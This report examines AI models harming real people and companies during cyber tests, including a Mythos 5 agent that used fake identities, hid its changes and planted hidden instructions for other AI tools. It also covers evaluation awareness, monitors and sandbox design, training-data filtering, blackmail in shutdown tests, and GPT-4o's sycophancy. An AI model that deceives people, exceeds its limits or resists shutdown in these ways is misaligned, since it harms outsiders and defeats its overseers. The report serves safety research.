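Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did far better than Mythos 5 on both tests, but neither did better than the older Opus 4.7 on the hacking exercise. The figures are therefore better evidence that Mythos 5 was unusually bad than that models are steadily improving. They also don't estimate how often the models would do harm in ordinary use, because another AI ran each exercise and tried to draw out bad behaviour, and few users will give a model an impossible hacking task.

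In every run where Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1 did severe harm, the model had first stated, correctly in this case, that its environment was fake. Mythos 5 made a similar statement in about three-quarters of its harmful runs. In the rest, it treated the computers as real but the people it met as bots or actors. This kind of test therefore cannot distinguish a model that would do harm only in a simulation it had correctly recognised from one that would also call the real internet fake and do harm there.

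Anthropic also measured biased reasoning directly by running each model five times through 12 simulated scenarios and having another AI score the reasoning from 1 (the best) to 10. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, Opus 5 about 1.7 and Mythos 5.1 about 1.6. Opus 4.7 scored slightly worse than Mythos 5 but did severe harm far less often in the hacking exercise, so biased reasoning alone cannot explain how often a model does harm.

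Anthropic warns that more capable models may recognise when they are being tested and behave better during tests, the usual concern about test awareness. In the hacking exercises, models behaved badly because they thought nobody could get hurt. A model that suspects a test may therefore be safer or more dangerous outside the test than in it.

### One supplier, four companies

Irregular's error affected other developers too. OpenAI said that its models, also told they were offline, had reached the internet in Irregular's tests. CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* covered a similar admission in August. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) quotes Meta blaming a misconfiguration by Irregular. In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. Sabin reports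 that Gemini stopped as soon as it identified the companies as real.

Irregular says the disclosures all concern the same underlying issue. Constantin (2026) argues in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that they are therefore evidence about how companies manage a supplier, because they stem from one badly configured test environment. They would be evidence about what models can do if four developers had separately lost control of four models. Axios makes a similar point in a correction to *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, which states that, according to Anthropic, the models did not "escape".

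Constantin is right about how the models got online. But because much the same fault gave Gemini and Opus 4.7 internet access, what they did next can be compared. Gemini reportedly stopped when it recognised real companies, while Opus 4.7 recognised one and continued. Irregular says that the great majority of runs stayed inside the simulation. The comparison is rough because the exercises differed and the public accounts of Gemini are short, but the open connection alone does not explain the harm.

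### Sealing the room and telling the truth about it

Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if Irregular's environments had been isolated as intended. This is hard to dispute, since every victim was on the internet and no model had to exploit a flaw in the barrier to get online. The remedy also takes little work compared with what OpenAI had to rebuild. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to confirm before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, and to have the model try to get out first, under close supervision. Semafor reports that Irregular has cut off internet access entirely for the models it tests.

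Irregular argues that real attackers use the internet, so a test without it may underestimate how much a model could help them. A developer might then release a model with weaker safeguards than it needs.

Suppose, for illustration, that one test environment in a hundred is online by mistake, and that models in it behave as they did in Anthropic's hacking exercise. Mythos 5 would then do severe harm outside the test in 0.82% of all runs, and Opus 5 in 0.31%. If better checks reduced the share of environments online by mistake to one in a thousand, the figure for Mythos 5 would fall to 0.08%. In this example, a modest improvement in checking reduces severe harm more than replacing Mythos 5 with Opus 5 does.

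The calculation treats the barrier and the model's behaviour as independent, but in these tests the assurance that the environment was isolated encouraged the behaviour that made a leak dangerous. Attacking everything within reach is harmless in a properly sealed environment, and may even be the purpose of the exercise. A developer who believes the environment is sealed therefore has little reason to tell the model to be careful, or to check that it is.

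Training may produce the same habit without anyone telling the model that it is offline. Many of Anthropic's training tasks take place in simulations, and the company suspects its models may tend to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. In one training task, Mythos 5 bought a ticket with a colleague's payment card, reasoning that it was in a sandbox anyway. The shop was fake, so nobody lost money. Reckless or dishonest acts that the model excused in this way appeared in about 0.025% of its training episodes.

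The link to the incidents is plausible but unproven. The excuse became less common as Mythos 5's training went on, so training does not seem to have rewarded it consistently. Anthropic has not found a single root cause. Opus 4.7's runs also show that a model can attack a real company without thinking that its environment is simulated.

None of this is a reason to connect a model to the internet, because a developer can isolate a model without telling it that nothing around it is real. Anthropic now asks partners to list the permitted targets and to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if somebody leaves a connection open, which would make the claim false.

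An instruction can also become less effective during a long run. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when researchers reminded it of its limits immediately before a harmful step, but in only 40% when three of its own turns came between the reminder and the step. A rule given once at the start of a 30-hour run may have little effect by the end, so the barrier still has to work.

Better training could make a model less dependent on reminders. When Anthropic trained Mythos 5, it had early versions of suitable exercises, including impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It trained one version with these exercises and one without. Staff found the version without them much more usable, and Anthropic's safety tests showed only a small difference between the two, so the company released the more usable one. It now considers leaving the exercises out a mistake.

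## Testing with internet access on purpose

In July 2026, agents running on Mythos 5 attacked strangers on the internet during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines advanced AI models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so unlike OpenAI's agents, they had no barrier to break. Unlike the agents in Anthropic's tests, they had not been wrongly told they were offline.

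### The UK institute's test

AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to find a protected piece of data. It ran seven models, for a total of 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, says the agents had internet access because a capable human attacker would have it and because the agents needed to download tools. Open access was standard in AISI's hacking tests, but AISI restricted network access in all its other tests. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

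AISI protected itself better than it protected outsiders. Each agent ran in a virtual machine that isolated it from AISI's other systems. But AISI did not tell the agents to leave outsiders alone or to avoid deceiving people, because it had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed those instructions. AISI also had no monitoring designed to follow a test as it ran.

In the worst run, a Mythos 5 agent attempted a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker hides harmful code in software that others will install. The agent proposed a malicious change to a public project on GitHub, then created several fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. It also sent files to real people and planted hidden instructions for other people's AI coding tools. One agent left public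 notes on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it left.

The maintainer refused the change, and a member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in a secure, isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided because people were vigilant, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

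The unauthorised activity started on 25 July. AISI noticed it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

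The count of nine runs comes from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI gave all seven models internet access, so access alone cannot explain why Mythos 5 did so much worse than the other six.

As in the other incidents, some of the agents were stuck. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the task. But in other runs, the agent had the instructions it needed to solve the challenge properly and attacked outsiders anyway.

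### Why this is not a controlled comparison

Mythos 5 misbehaved in 21% of its runs at AISI, whereas Anthropic's first search of its own hacking tests found six bad runs in about 141,000. The rate at AISI was almost 5,000 times higher, but this difference is very weak evidence about the effect of connecting a model on purpose. Anthropic's total covers runs of all kinds, not just those in which Mythos 5 faced a very hard task with an open connection. The instructions also differed, and the runs at AISI were not independent, since some agents built on what earlier ones had left behind.

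The larger problem is that AISI has not reported an offline version of the same test. Without internet access, Mythos 5 might have given up or attacked the barrier keeping it offline. The OpenAI and Anthropic cases can't substitute for that test, because in both, the harm to outsiders happened after the models got online.

AISI reports that no agent tried to break out of the sandbox or attack its systems, whereas OpenAI's agents spent weeks doing both. An agent that already has internet access has less reason to attack its surroundings, so connecting it may shift some of the danger from the testers to everyone else.

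Giving a model internet access on purpose does not remove the danger to the testers. AISI had earlier described a hacking test that was impossible to solve because of a configuration mistake. The model wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own test systems, which set off a security alert but did no damage. That case was a warning about combining open access with impossible tasks, which happened again in some of the July runs.

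### The argument over where to test

Security companies have studied malware in offline sandboxes for a generation so that it cannot infect anyone. *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026), a Bloomberg article reprinted in Claims Journal, describes how specialists began to reconsider this practice after the summer's incidents. Dan Lahav, whose company Irregular ran the misconfigured tests at Anthropic and elsewhere, argued that testers need to get "as close as possible to the actual threat scenario" to measure what a model can do. He was among those who thought testers might have to give some models controlled access to lifelike online systems, and even to the internet itself.

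Other experts instead favored stronger isolation. Harpreet Sidhu, who leads cybersecurity at the consulting company Accenture, told Alspach that "you need true air gap so that these agents can't jump". Andrew Scott of the security company Todyl considered stronger isolation part of the responsibility of developing models skilled at hacking.

How much a sealed test understates a model's ability probably depends on the skill. A model needs little from the internet to find a flaw in a program that testers have given it, but to break in by tricking an employee, it needs a real employee or a convincing imitation. AISI had never before seen a model aim social engineering (manipulating people to get past security) at real people, and it could not have seen that in a sealed range with no outsiders.

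AISI's follow-up work weakens this argument for connected tests. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) built 100 simulated hacking challenges in which another AI wrote the replies of every website and program, so that nothing the model did could reach a real person. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four models did so in at most 1% of runs. Offline tests could therefore reveal the behaviour once the researchers knew to include outsiders for the model to attack. The connected test found it first, to the detriment of people who had not agreed to take part.

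A full air gap is also harder for outside testers than Sidhu's advice suggests. Most developers keep their best models' weights to themselves, so a tester has to use the developer's API, a service that passes text to the model and returns its replies. Anthropic now asks outside testers to run hacking tests with no internet access by default and to permit only one outside connection, to the model's API. Even this strict setup leaves one link open, which only a tester who holds the weights can remove.

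The two camps disagree less in practice than their statements suggest. Lahav asked for controlled access, not an open connection, and Anthropic allows exceptions to its default, depending on whether testers can reliably detect and halt a run that goes out of bounds. AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access each time. Open access was meant to make its tests more informative, but it left AISI with fewer of them for about two months, because AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after the incident. It could resume most of its testing by 1 October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

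### When the model suspects a test

Artificial test environments create another problem if the model recognises them. Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI models for deception, warns that a model able both to deceive and to recognise tests could appear harmless during testing and behave differently after release.

A test can also exaggerate the danger if the model suspects it is being tested. This may have happened in Anthropic's hacking exercises, where models did harm after concluding that their surroundings were fake.

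AI models have quickly become more likely to consider that they might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. In the 100 simulated challenges, Mythos 5 considered this in only 2% of runs. Newer Claude models considered it far more often and attacked far less often. Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver malicious code in 0.3% of runs and Opus 5.5 in none. Järviniemi and colleagues cannot say whether the newer models are better behaved or just better at recognising the test.

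AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that by December, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model can consider this possibility without believing it, and a model that suspects a test may still act as it would otherwise. Anthropic has tried to measure something closer to influence, using tools that read a model's internal state to look for cases where a belief in being tested shaped a real choice. According to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), it found such cases in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. As cheema complains, Anthropic has said little about whether the belief made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

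### Would a real connection help?

Some models notice when the internet is fake. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of the simulated challenges that its tools were returning fabricated results. The figure was 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for the others. A live connection would remove the reason for that suspicion, but a model may still be suspicious. At AISI, Mythos 5 was on the real internet and still referred to the people it was attacking as "personas". In later experiments it often argued that the project's maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, although a human programmer who used Claude would have the same file.

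Cues unrelated to the network can also make a test recognizable. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, separated suspicion caused by the surroundings from suspicion caused by the task. They took records of AISI staff using Claude Code for ordinary work and had an AI simulate sessions on the same tasks. They then showed models a real session and a simulated one and asked which came from a test. The best model, a pre-release version of Opus 4.5, chose correctly 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But when the simulated session gave the model a chance to sabotage safety research, every model judged it more test-like than real work, even though the same software produced the surroundings.

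The models therefore recognized the test more from the task than from the simulation. This is the best available evidence on the question, and it suggests that internet access would do little to lower the 96%. But it comes from models released in 2025, and newer ones may spot flaws in a simulation that those models missed. None of these studies ran the same alignment test on a model with and without a live connection, which would answer the question more directly.

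Souly and colleagues also point out that when a task makes a model suspect it is being tested, this matters less if the task also occurs in real use. A model that suspects a test whenever someone asks it to work on AI safety will suspect one in a real laboratory too, so its behaviour in the test is still a fair guide to its behaviour there. Suspicion is a bigger problem in rare, high-stakes situations that models have so far met almost entirely in tests.

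An agent can also identify its testers from their own equipment. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes an experiment in which researchers put an agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox whose only outside connection was to language models, and asked it to find out where it was. It identified AISI from addresses and security certificates, worked out an employee's full name from a username, and reconstructed a history of AISI's research from a list of more than a thousand model names. When the researchers hid some of these details, it found other ways to recover them, such as connecting directly to external services and reading their certificates. A connection can therefore supply clues as well as remove them. Removing every detail might not work either, because an empty environment is also a sign of a test.

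### Between sealed and open

Testers do not have to choose between an air gap and the whole internet.

| Design | What the agent can still do | What testers give up |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated internet, with an AI writing the replies | Visit, log in to or attack any site the AI can imitate | The behaviour of genuine software, and realism for models that spot invented replies |
| Recorded copies of websites | Read real pages | Pages nobody saved, recent changes and any response from the site |
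| Approved addresses, for reading only | Read current pages on those sites | Every other site, and tasks that involve posting or logging in |
| Approved addresses, with sending allowed | Use those sites much as a person would | Every other site, and the safety of people on the approved ones |
| Open internet, with a monitor that can block actions | Almost anything a human attacker could do online | Any guarantee that the monitor will catch harm in time |

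An ordinary list of approved addresses would not have prevented the worst part of AISI's incident. The agent proposed its malicious code on GitHub, a site a tester would probably have approved because many programming tasks need it. The list would have blocked Tor and the file-transfer service the agent used to send harmful files. Read-only access would have stopped much more, since an agent that can only fetch pages cannot open an account or propose a change to someone's code. Such an agent could still leak information through the addresses it requests, and the program enforcing the rule could have flaws, as Artifactory did at OpenAI.

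OpenAI now uses recorded copies for some jobs. They avoid the danger to other people's live systems, as long as the machine holding them has no route out. They work well for looking up documentation but are a poor test of hacking, because a saved page has no server behind it to break into and nobody to answer a message. Gaps may also make a model suspicious. Anthropic's internal research model, for example, took one missing file store as a sign that it was in a replica of the internet. A simulated internet can include characters for the model to deceive, which is why Järviniemi and colleagues could use one to study the attack, but the test is only as realistic as the AI that writes their replies.

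Live monitoring keeps tests the most realistic, but it also depends the most on catching every mistake. Anthropic has built a monitor for its own tests that looks for attempts to probe or escape the environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. If a similar monitor caught 95% of harmful actions and its misses were independent, there would be a 37% chance that it missed the first harmful action in at least one of nine runs like those of Mythos 5 at AISI. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on what the first action could do, because a fake account is easier to remove than malicious code that people have already installed.

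### Australia's guidance

On 12 November, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), Australia's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency, published *Securing AI testing environments* (2026). The guidance is for organisations that test AI for hacking ability or for use in cyber defence. It is particularly for tests where agents can run code or use networks and passwords, or where testers have weakened the model's safeguards. It does not cover AI in everyday operation.

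ASD tells testers to work out in advance how an agent could misuse its network access, tools and permissions. Any passwords or keys the agent holds should expire soon and be easy to revoke. Testers should rehearse emergency shutdowns and make sure operators can isolate systems or stop a test. ASD also warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. In July, ASD (2026) had already advised organisations to isolate agents and use several overlapping layers of control.

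AISI's experiments support the warning about prompts. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the July attack in a simulation, starting from the summary of earlier work that Mythos 5 used to keep track of a long task. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. With about four of these, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in every replay. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

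An explicit prohibition therefore worked far better than facts that left the model to draw its own conclusion, but it still failed 12% of the time. The model might obey such a rule more reliably in the testers' instructions, where it would normally appear, than in the model's summary. Even so, AISI (2026) now holds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

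The advice on shutdown depends on good monitoring. AISI stopped its agents quickly after an alert, but the problem had already gone on for three days. It has since started monitoring each test as it runs.

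## Models trained without certain knowledge

A language model keeps what it learned from the web even behind an air gap, so developers who want it to lack knowledge of people, or of some other subject, have to change its training text. So far researchers have tried this mainly with biology and medicine, which are much narrower subjects than people.

### Taking a subject out of the training text

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained language models from scratch after removing text related to biological weapons from the training data. They wanted a safeguard for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Developers usually train such models to refuse dangerous questions, but the knowledge stays in the weights, and anyone with a copy can undo the refusals with a little more training. EleutherAI, the research group that led the work, argued that a model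 that never learned bomb-making will probably be of little use to a bomb-maker, even if it answers every question.

The filter worked in two stages. First, the researchers used a language model to extract a list of 6,178 technical terms from about 15,000 papers on risky biology. A simple program then flagged every training document that contained two or more of them. The strong version of the filter dropped all the flagged documents, removing 8.4% of the main training text and 9.4% of a smaller, higher-quality set used at the end of training. The weak version did the same with the main text, but in the final set it kept flagged documents that a second model classified as harmless. In tests, the list caught 98% of the risky documents, but about half of what it flagged was harmless. Even the most elaborate filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

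The models had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights) and learned from 550 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. The researchers tested the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original test, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a harder version, the model rated each answer separately, so it could not compare them.

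| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky biology, options shown together | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Risky biology, each answer rated separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General knowledge, 57 subjects | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

Guessing would score about 25% on the first three tests. Filtering therefore removed almost all the knowledge measured by the harder version and less than half of that measured by the easier one, with little or no loss elsewhere. But the unfiltered model was weak, so these scores provide little evidence about a model that could really help someone make a weapon.

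O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 305 million tokens of the relevant biology, whereas a few hundred steps or fewer usually defeat safeguards that developers add after training. But Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that the computing for this retraining would cost less than $100. This assumes the attacker already has suitable text, which O'Brien and colleagues expect to be harder to obtain. The makers of the biology test reported spending over $200,000 on it and related datasets.

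### Does filtering work better on larger models?

So far, removing a subject from a model's training data seems to limit what the model learns about it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and removed individual words and phrases from the training data. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. When they removed whole documents instead, the equivalent figure was about one-thirtieth. Both effects grew with model size.

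Maiwald and colleagues found the same trend in models that predict protein sequences. Leaving virus proteins out of the training data hurt performance on those proteins more in larger models, and barely affected performance on other proteins. But retraining on the missing proteins restored the lost ability for less than $80, even in the largest model, with 3 billion parameters.

Besides leaving out text on a subject, developers can train a model to predict such text poorly. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) alternated normal training with steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text. An attacker then needed over 20 times as much medical text to restore the knowledge of a 1-billion-parameter model as after filtering alone.

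AI companies have begun to filter too. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report that removing weapons information reduced an Anthropic model's accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33%, measured relative to guessing. OpenAI says it filtered hazardous biology from the training text of an open-weight model, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). Companies publish few details, so outsiders cannot tell how thorough the filtering is. Anthropic also warns that some dangerous knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them.

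Filtering may not keep growing stronger as models get larger. Rathi and Radford point out that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses or that it finds with a search tool. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien, the lead researcher on *Deep Ignorance*, expects that aggressive filtering may work for a time but "won't hold up as model capabilities improve". The experiments that found filtering growing stronger, including one on language models that Maiwald and colleagues cite, used models with at most 5 billion parameters. The leading models are far larger, so these results cannot rule out the reversal that O'Brien expects.

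### An open-book exam

Filtering removed facts from the models but not the ability to read and use them, so supplying those facts gets around the protection without retraining. O'Brien and colleagues prepared 1,000 questions from summaries of risky biology papers and tested the models in two ways. In the closed-book version, a model saw only the question. In the open-book version, it also saw the summary containing the answer, and the filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered one.

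A model with a search tool can look up what was left out of its training, so internet access can undo the protection without anyone changing the weights. Tests of ordinary, unfiltered models suggest that retrieved text also weakens other safeguards. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), models gave harmful answers most often when a retrieved document contained the harmful information, even when the source was as innocuous as Wikipedia. *SafeSearch* (2025) found that models acting as search agents produced harmful output up to twice as often as the models they were built on.

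O'Brien and colleagues partly closed the gap with circuit breaking, a form of extra training that scrambles how a model processes dangerous material. Models with this training did badly on the questions even when given text that contained the answers. But no defence they tried withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

They also note that someone who can give a model a search tool could use the tool without the model, which is a reason not to worry too much. This is a good reply if the danger is a person looking for a single fact, but a weaker one if the person needs help understanding and combining fifty papers. It fails if the danger is the AI itself, because a misaligned agent would do its own searching.

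A model filtered to lack certain knowledge therefore also needs to be isolated from incoming material that could supply it. Read-only access would have prevented much of the harm in AISI's test, where the danger lay in what the agent sent out, but it gives a filtered model no protection because the model can still read the missing material. A data diode that points towards the AI fails for the same reason. An air gap works only while nobody carries the wrong documents across it or pastes them into a conversation.

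The gap can also be useful. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could keep sensitive documents in a separate database and let the model consult them only when working for trusted users. The same model would then be able to draw on those documents for a vaccine laboratory but not for the general public. This works only if the company controls the model's other sources of information, which it cannot do once it has published the weights.

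### An AI that knows little about people

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used "stunting" to mean limiting an AI's intellectual faculties or the information it can get. The right amount of stunting is hard to find. According to a reader's comment on *Superintelligence 13*, a set of reading-group notes, Bostrom said that an AI with enough ability to be useful might also have enough to improve itself. The notes add that stunting may only delay a superintelligence, and a less careful developer's AI could then overtake it.

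Limiting an AI's knowledge of people would be much more drastic than removing a branch of biology. O'Brien and colleagues could drop a tenth of their documents and still train a normal model on the rest. Nearly everything people write reveals something about what they want, fear or find convincing, so a filter that removed all of that would leave very little text. The realistic way to build such an AI is to train it on something else, such as a computer-generated world, but that would give up most of what makes language models useful.

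Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, nevertheless argue that researchers should take the idea seriously. Their main example is an AI that designs a transport system for a new city. People test it on made-up cities, and its designs look good and come with persuasive arguments. If the AI has no information about people, the best explanation for a design that looks good is that it is good. If the AI has a detailed model of human approval, it may have found a design that merely looks good, which is easier to produce. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to an exam in which a student who studied the subject and one who studied only past papers may get the same mark, but the mark is better evidence of what the first student knows.

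Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about mistakes in building the AI, such as a programmer accidentally reversing the sign of its goal so that it minimises what it should maximise. An AI meant to solve puzzles would become bad at puzzles, whereas one with an accurate account of human wishes might try to frustrate those wishes. They claim only that the very worst outcomes depend on information about people, not that the puzzle-solver would be safe. Finally, knowledge of human psychology would help an AI predict what its overseers will overlook and how to mislead them. The persuasion experiments did not test this, because they varied only what a model knew about one listener.

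### What such an AI would miss

The strongest objection is that most useful work is for people. An AI that had never learned how people stand on a moving train might design a train that brakes hard enough to throw them over. An engineer might well notice the fault, since the AI would not be hiding it, but the AI could not warn anyone. The engineers would have to think of every human need themselves and write it into the instructions. Kumar and Garrabrant concede that explicit instructions usually leave out things people care about. They also concede that even abstract puzzles contain some information about their designers, so complete ignorance may be impossible.

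*On the Utility of Learning About Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll et al., 2019) measured a small version of this problem in a cooperative cooking game. AI players that had learned without any information about humans did very well with copies of themselves. When paired with a simulated human, they did significantly worse than players designed to work with it. The pattern also appeared with real people, though less strongly. The AI players did worse because they acted as if their partners would behave as they did. This does little harm in a game, but it could cause serious accidents elsewhere.

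Keeping an AI ignorant of the people who supervise it would also mean giving up close oversight, because it learns something about them each time they correct its reasoning.

Withholding knowledge from a model might still be worthwhile for some tasks. A system that proves theorems does not need to know what people want, and a computer can check its proofs. Kumar and Garrabrant think the choice is close to all or nothing, and that developers should decide early whether a system will model people very well or not at all. Isolating a finished language model achieves neither, because the model keeps a detailed picture of people that would help it deceive them, and that picture slowly goes out of date.

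### Raising an AI among people

*Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012) recommends connecting an early AI closely to the internet and to a wide range of people, which is nearly the opposite of stunting it. Goertzel and Pitt were developing OpenCog, an open-source project aimed at artificial general intelligence. They doubted that anyone could guarantee such an AI would be safe, and close connection was one of the ways they proposed to improve the odds.

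Goertzel and Pitt expected two benefits. Many people could teach the AI at once, for example by meeting it as a character in an online game and reacting to its behavior. The AI could also use the internet to learn what people value and where they disagree. Teaching would follow the AI's development, much as a child learns to share toys before discussing justice, and the teachers would have to live by the principles they taught. Goertzel and Pitt also wanted the AI to rewrite its own code in isolation as little as possible, because regular contact with people would make it less likely to change in ways nobody wanted.

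Goertzel and Pitt saw that the internet was a flawed source for an AI to learn from. People online gather with those who already agree with them and argue in very short messages, so they called for new tools to help people with opposed views hold long, serious conversations. They also acknowledged that the plan for self-improvement works only if the AI has a "strong in-built motivation" to consult others. If the AI must already want people's advice, contact with people cannot be what makes it safe.

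### Knowing and caring

A swindler may know exactly what an elderly customer values and use that knowledge to empty her bank account. A kind neighbour may bake her a cake with nuts in it, not knowing that she is allergic. More time with her could teach the neighbour about the allergy, but it wouldn't make the swindler care about her. In the simple model of risk, a misaligned AI's knowledge of people mainly raises q, the chance that a harmful attempt succeeds, while concern for people would lower p, the chance that the AI makes such an attempt.

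Language models can have the knowledge without reliably acting on the concern. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier tests in which models from across the industry sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Blackmail works only if the blackmailer understands what the victim fears. In Anthropic's hacking tests, too, extra facts alone were not enough to stop models that were mistaken about their surroundings.

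Filtering experiments also suggest that models acquire knowledge and tendencies in different ways. O'Brien and colleagues note that removing toxic text has sometimes made models easier to misuse, although removing text about biology made them reliably ignorant of it. They suspect that models learn precise facts from a small share of documents, whereas a tendency such as rudeness or obedience needs no precise knowledge and can arise from almost any text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly concludes that filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. A model can also learn to refuse questions about a subject it hardly understands. When Rathi and Radford taught models to refuse medical questions, the model trained with medical words removed refused about twice as often as the unfiltered one.

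The kind of text and feedback a model gets in training shifts its behaviour. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained 6.9-billion-parameter models with varying amounts of writing about AI. Extra documents about well-behaved AIs cut the models' scores for misaligned behaviour from 45% to 9%, and extra documents about misbehaving AIs raised them. Later training weakened both effects without removing them. Kutasov and colleagues found that training older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut the models' own misbehaviour on one test to about zero. Neither improvement required a live internet connection, though a low test score doesn't prove that a model cares about people.

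An internet connection mostly gives a model knowledge. When today's language models browse the web or talk to a customer, their weights normally stay the same, so a model may learn what the customer wants without becoming more inclined to provide it. Contact can change a model's inclinations only if developers train it on the results, as Goertzel and Pitt proposed. Kumar and Garrabrant's objection then applies, because OpenCog was to begin by seeking its teacher's approval, and an AI that learns from approval may learn to look good instead of to do good. Goertzel and Pitt themselves trace human empathy partly to touch in infancy and other features of having a human body, so an AI may start without much of what enables a child to care about the people it grows up among.

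The claim that an isolated AI will harm people because it does not understand them is persuasive for accidents but weak for deliberate harm. Information about what people need helps an AI that already cares about them serve them better, but an AI that does not care could use it against them.

Developers can also give an isolated model a good deal of human contact by having staff and volunteers talk to it and training it on what they say. Reproducing the variety of people that Goertzel and Pitt had in mind would be harder, because a few hundred testers, most of whom know they are testing an AI, will not bring the range of needs and moods that millions of strangers would.

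## A ChatGPT update whose fault appeared only in public use

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and endorsed some of their bad ideas. The update had passed the company's tests. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, and users noticed the fault. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. Critics of isolation claim that people discover an AI's faults by living with it (premise 10), and this update is a well-documented example.

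### How the update got through

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a stage of training in which the model writes responses, OpenAI scores them with several reward signals, and the training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI thinks this signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. Its shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the fault to too much focus on short-term feedback.

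Before the launch, OpenAI made four kinds of checks.

| Check | Result | Why it did not stop the update |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of skills such as maths, coding and chat | Generally good | None of them measured flattery |
| Conversations with expert testers | Some testers felt the model was slightly off | They had no numbers to set against the good scores |
| Safety tests | Did not block the launch | They looked mostly for harm by malicious users |
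| A trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the update | People can enjoy being flattered |

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy, the usual name for this kind of flattery, for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. But that work was not yet part of its pre-launch checks, so the company had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores because a few testers felt uneasy about it. It released the update, and a week later described that decision as "the wrong call".

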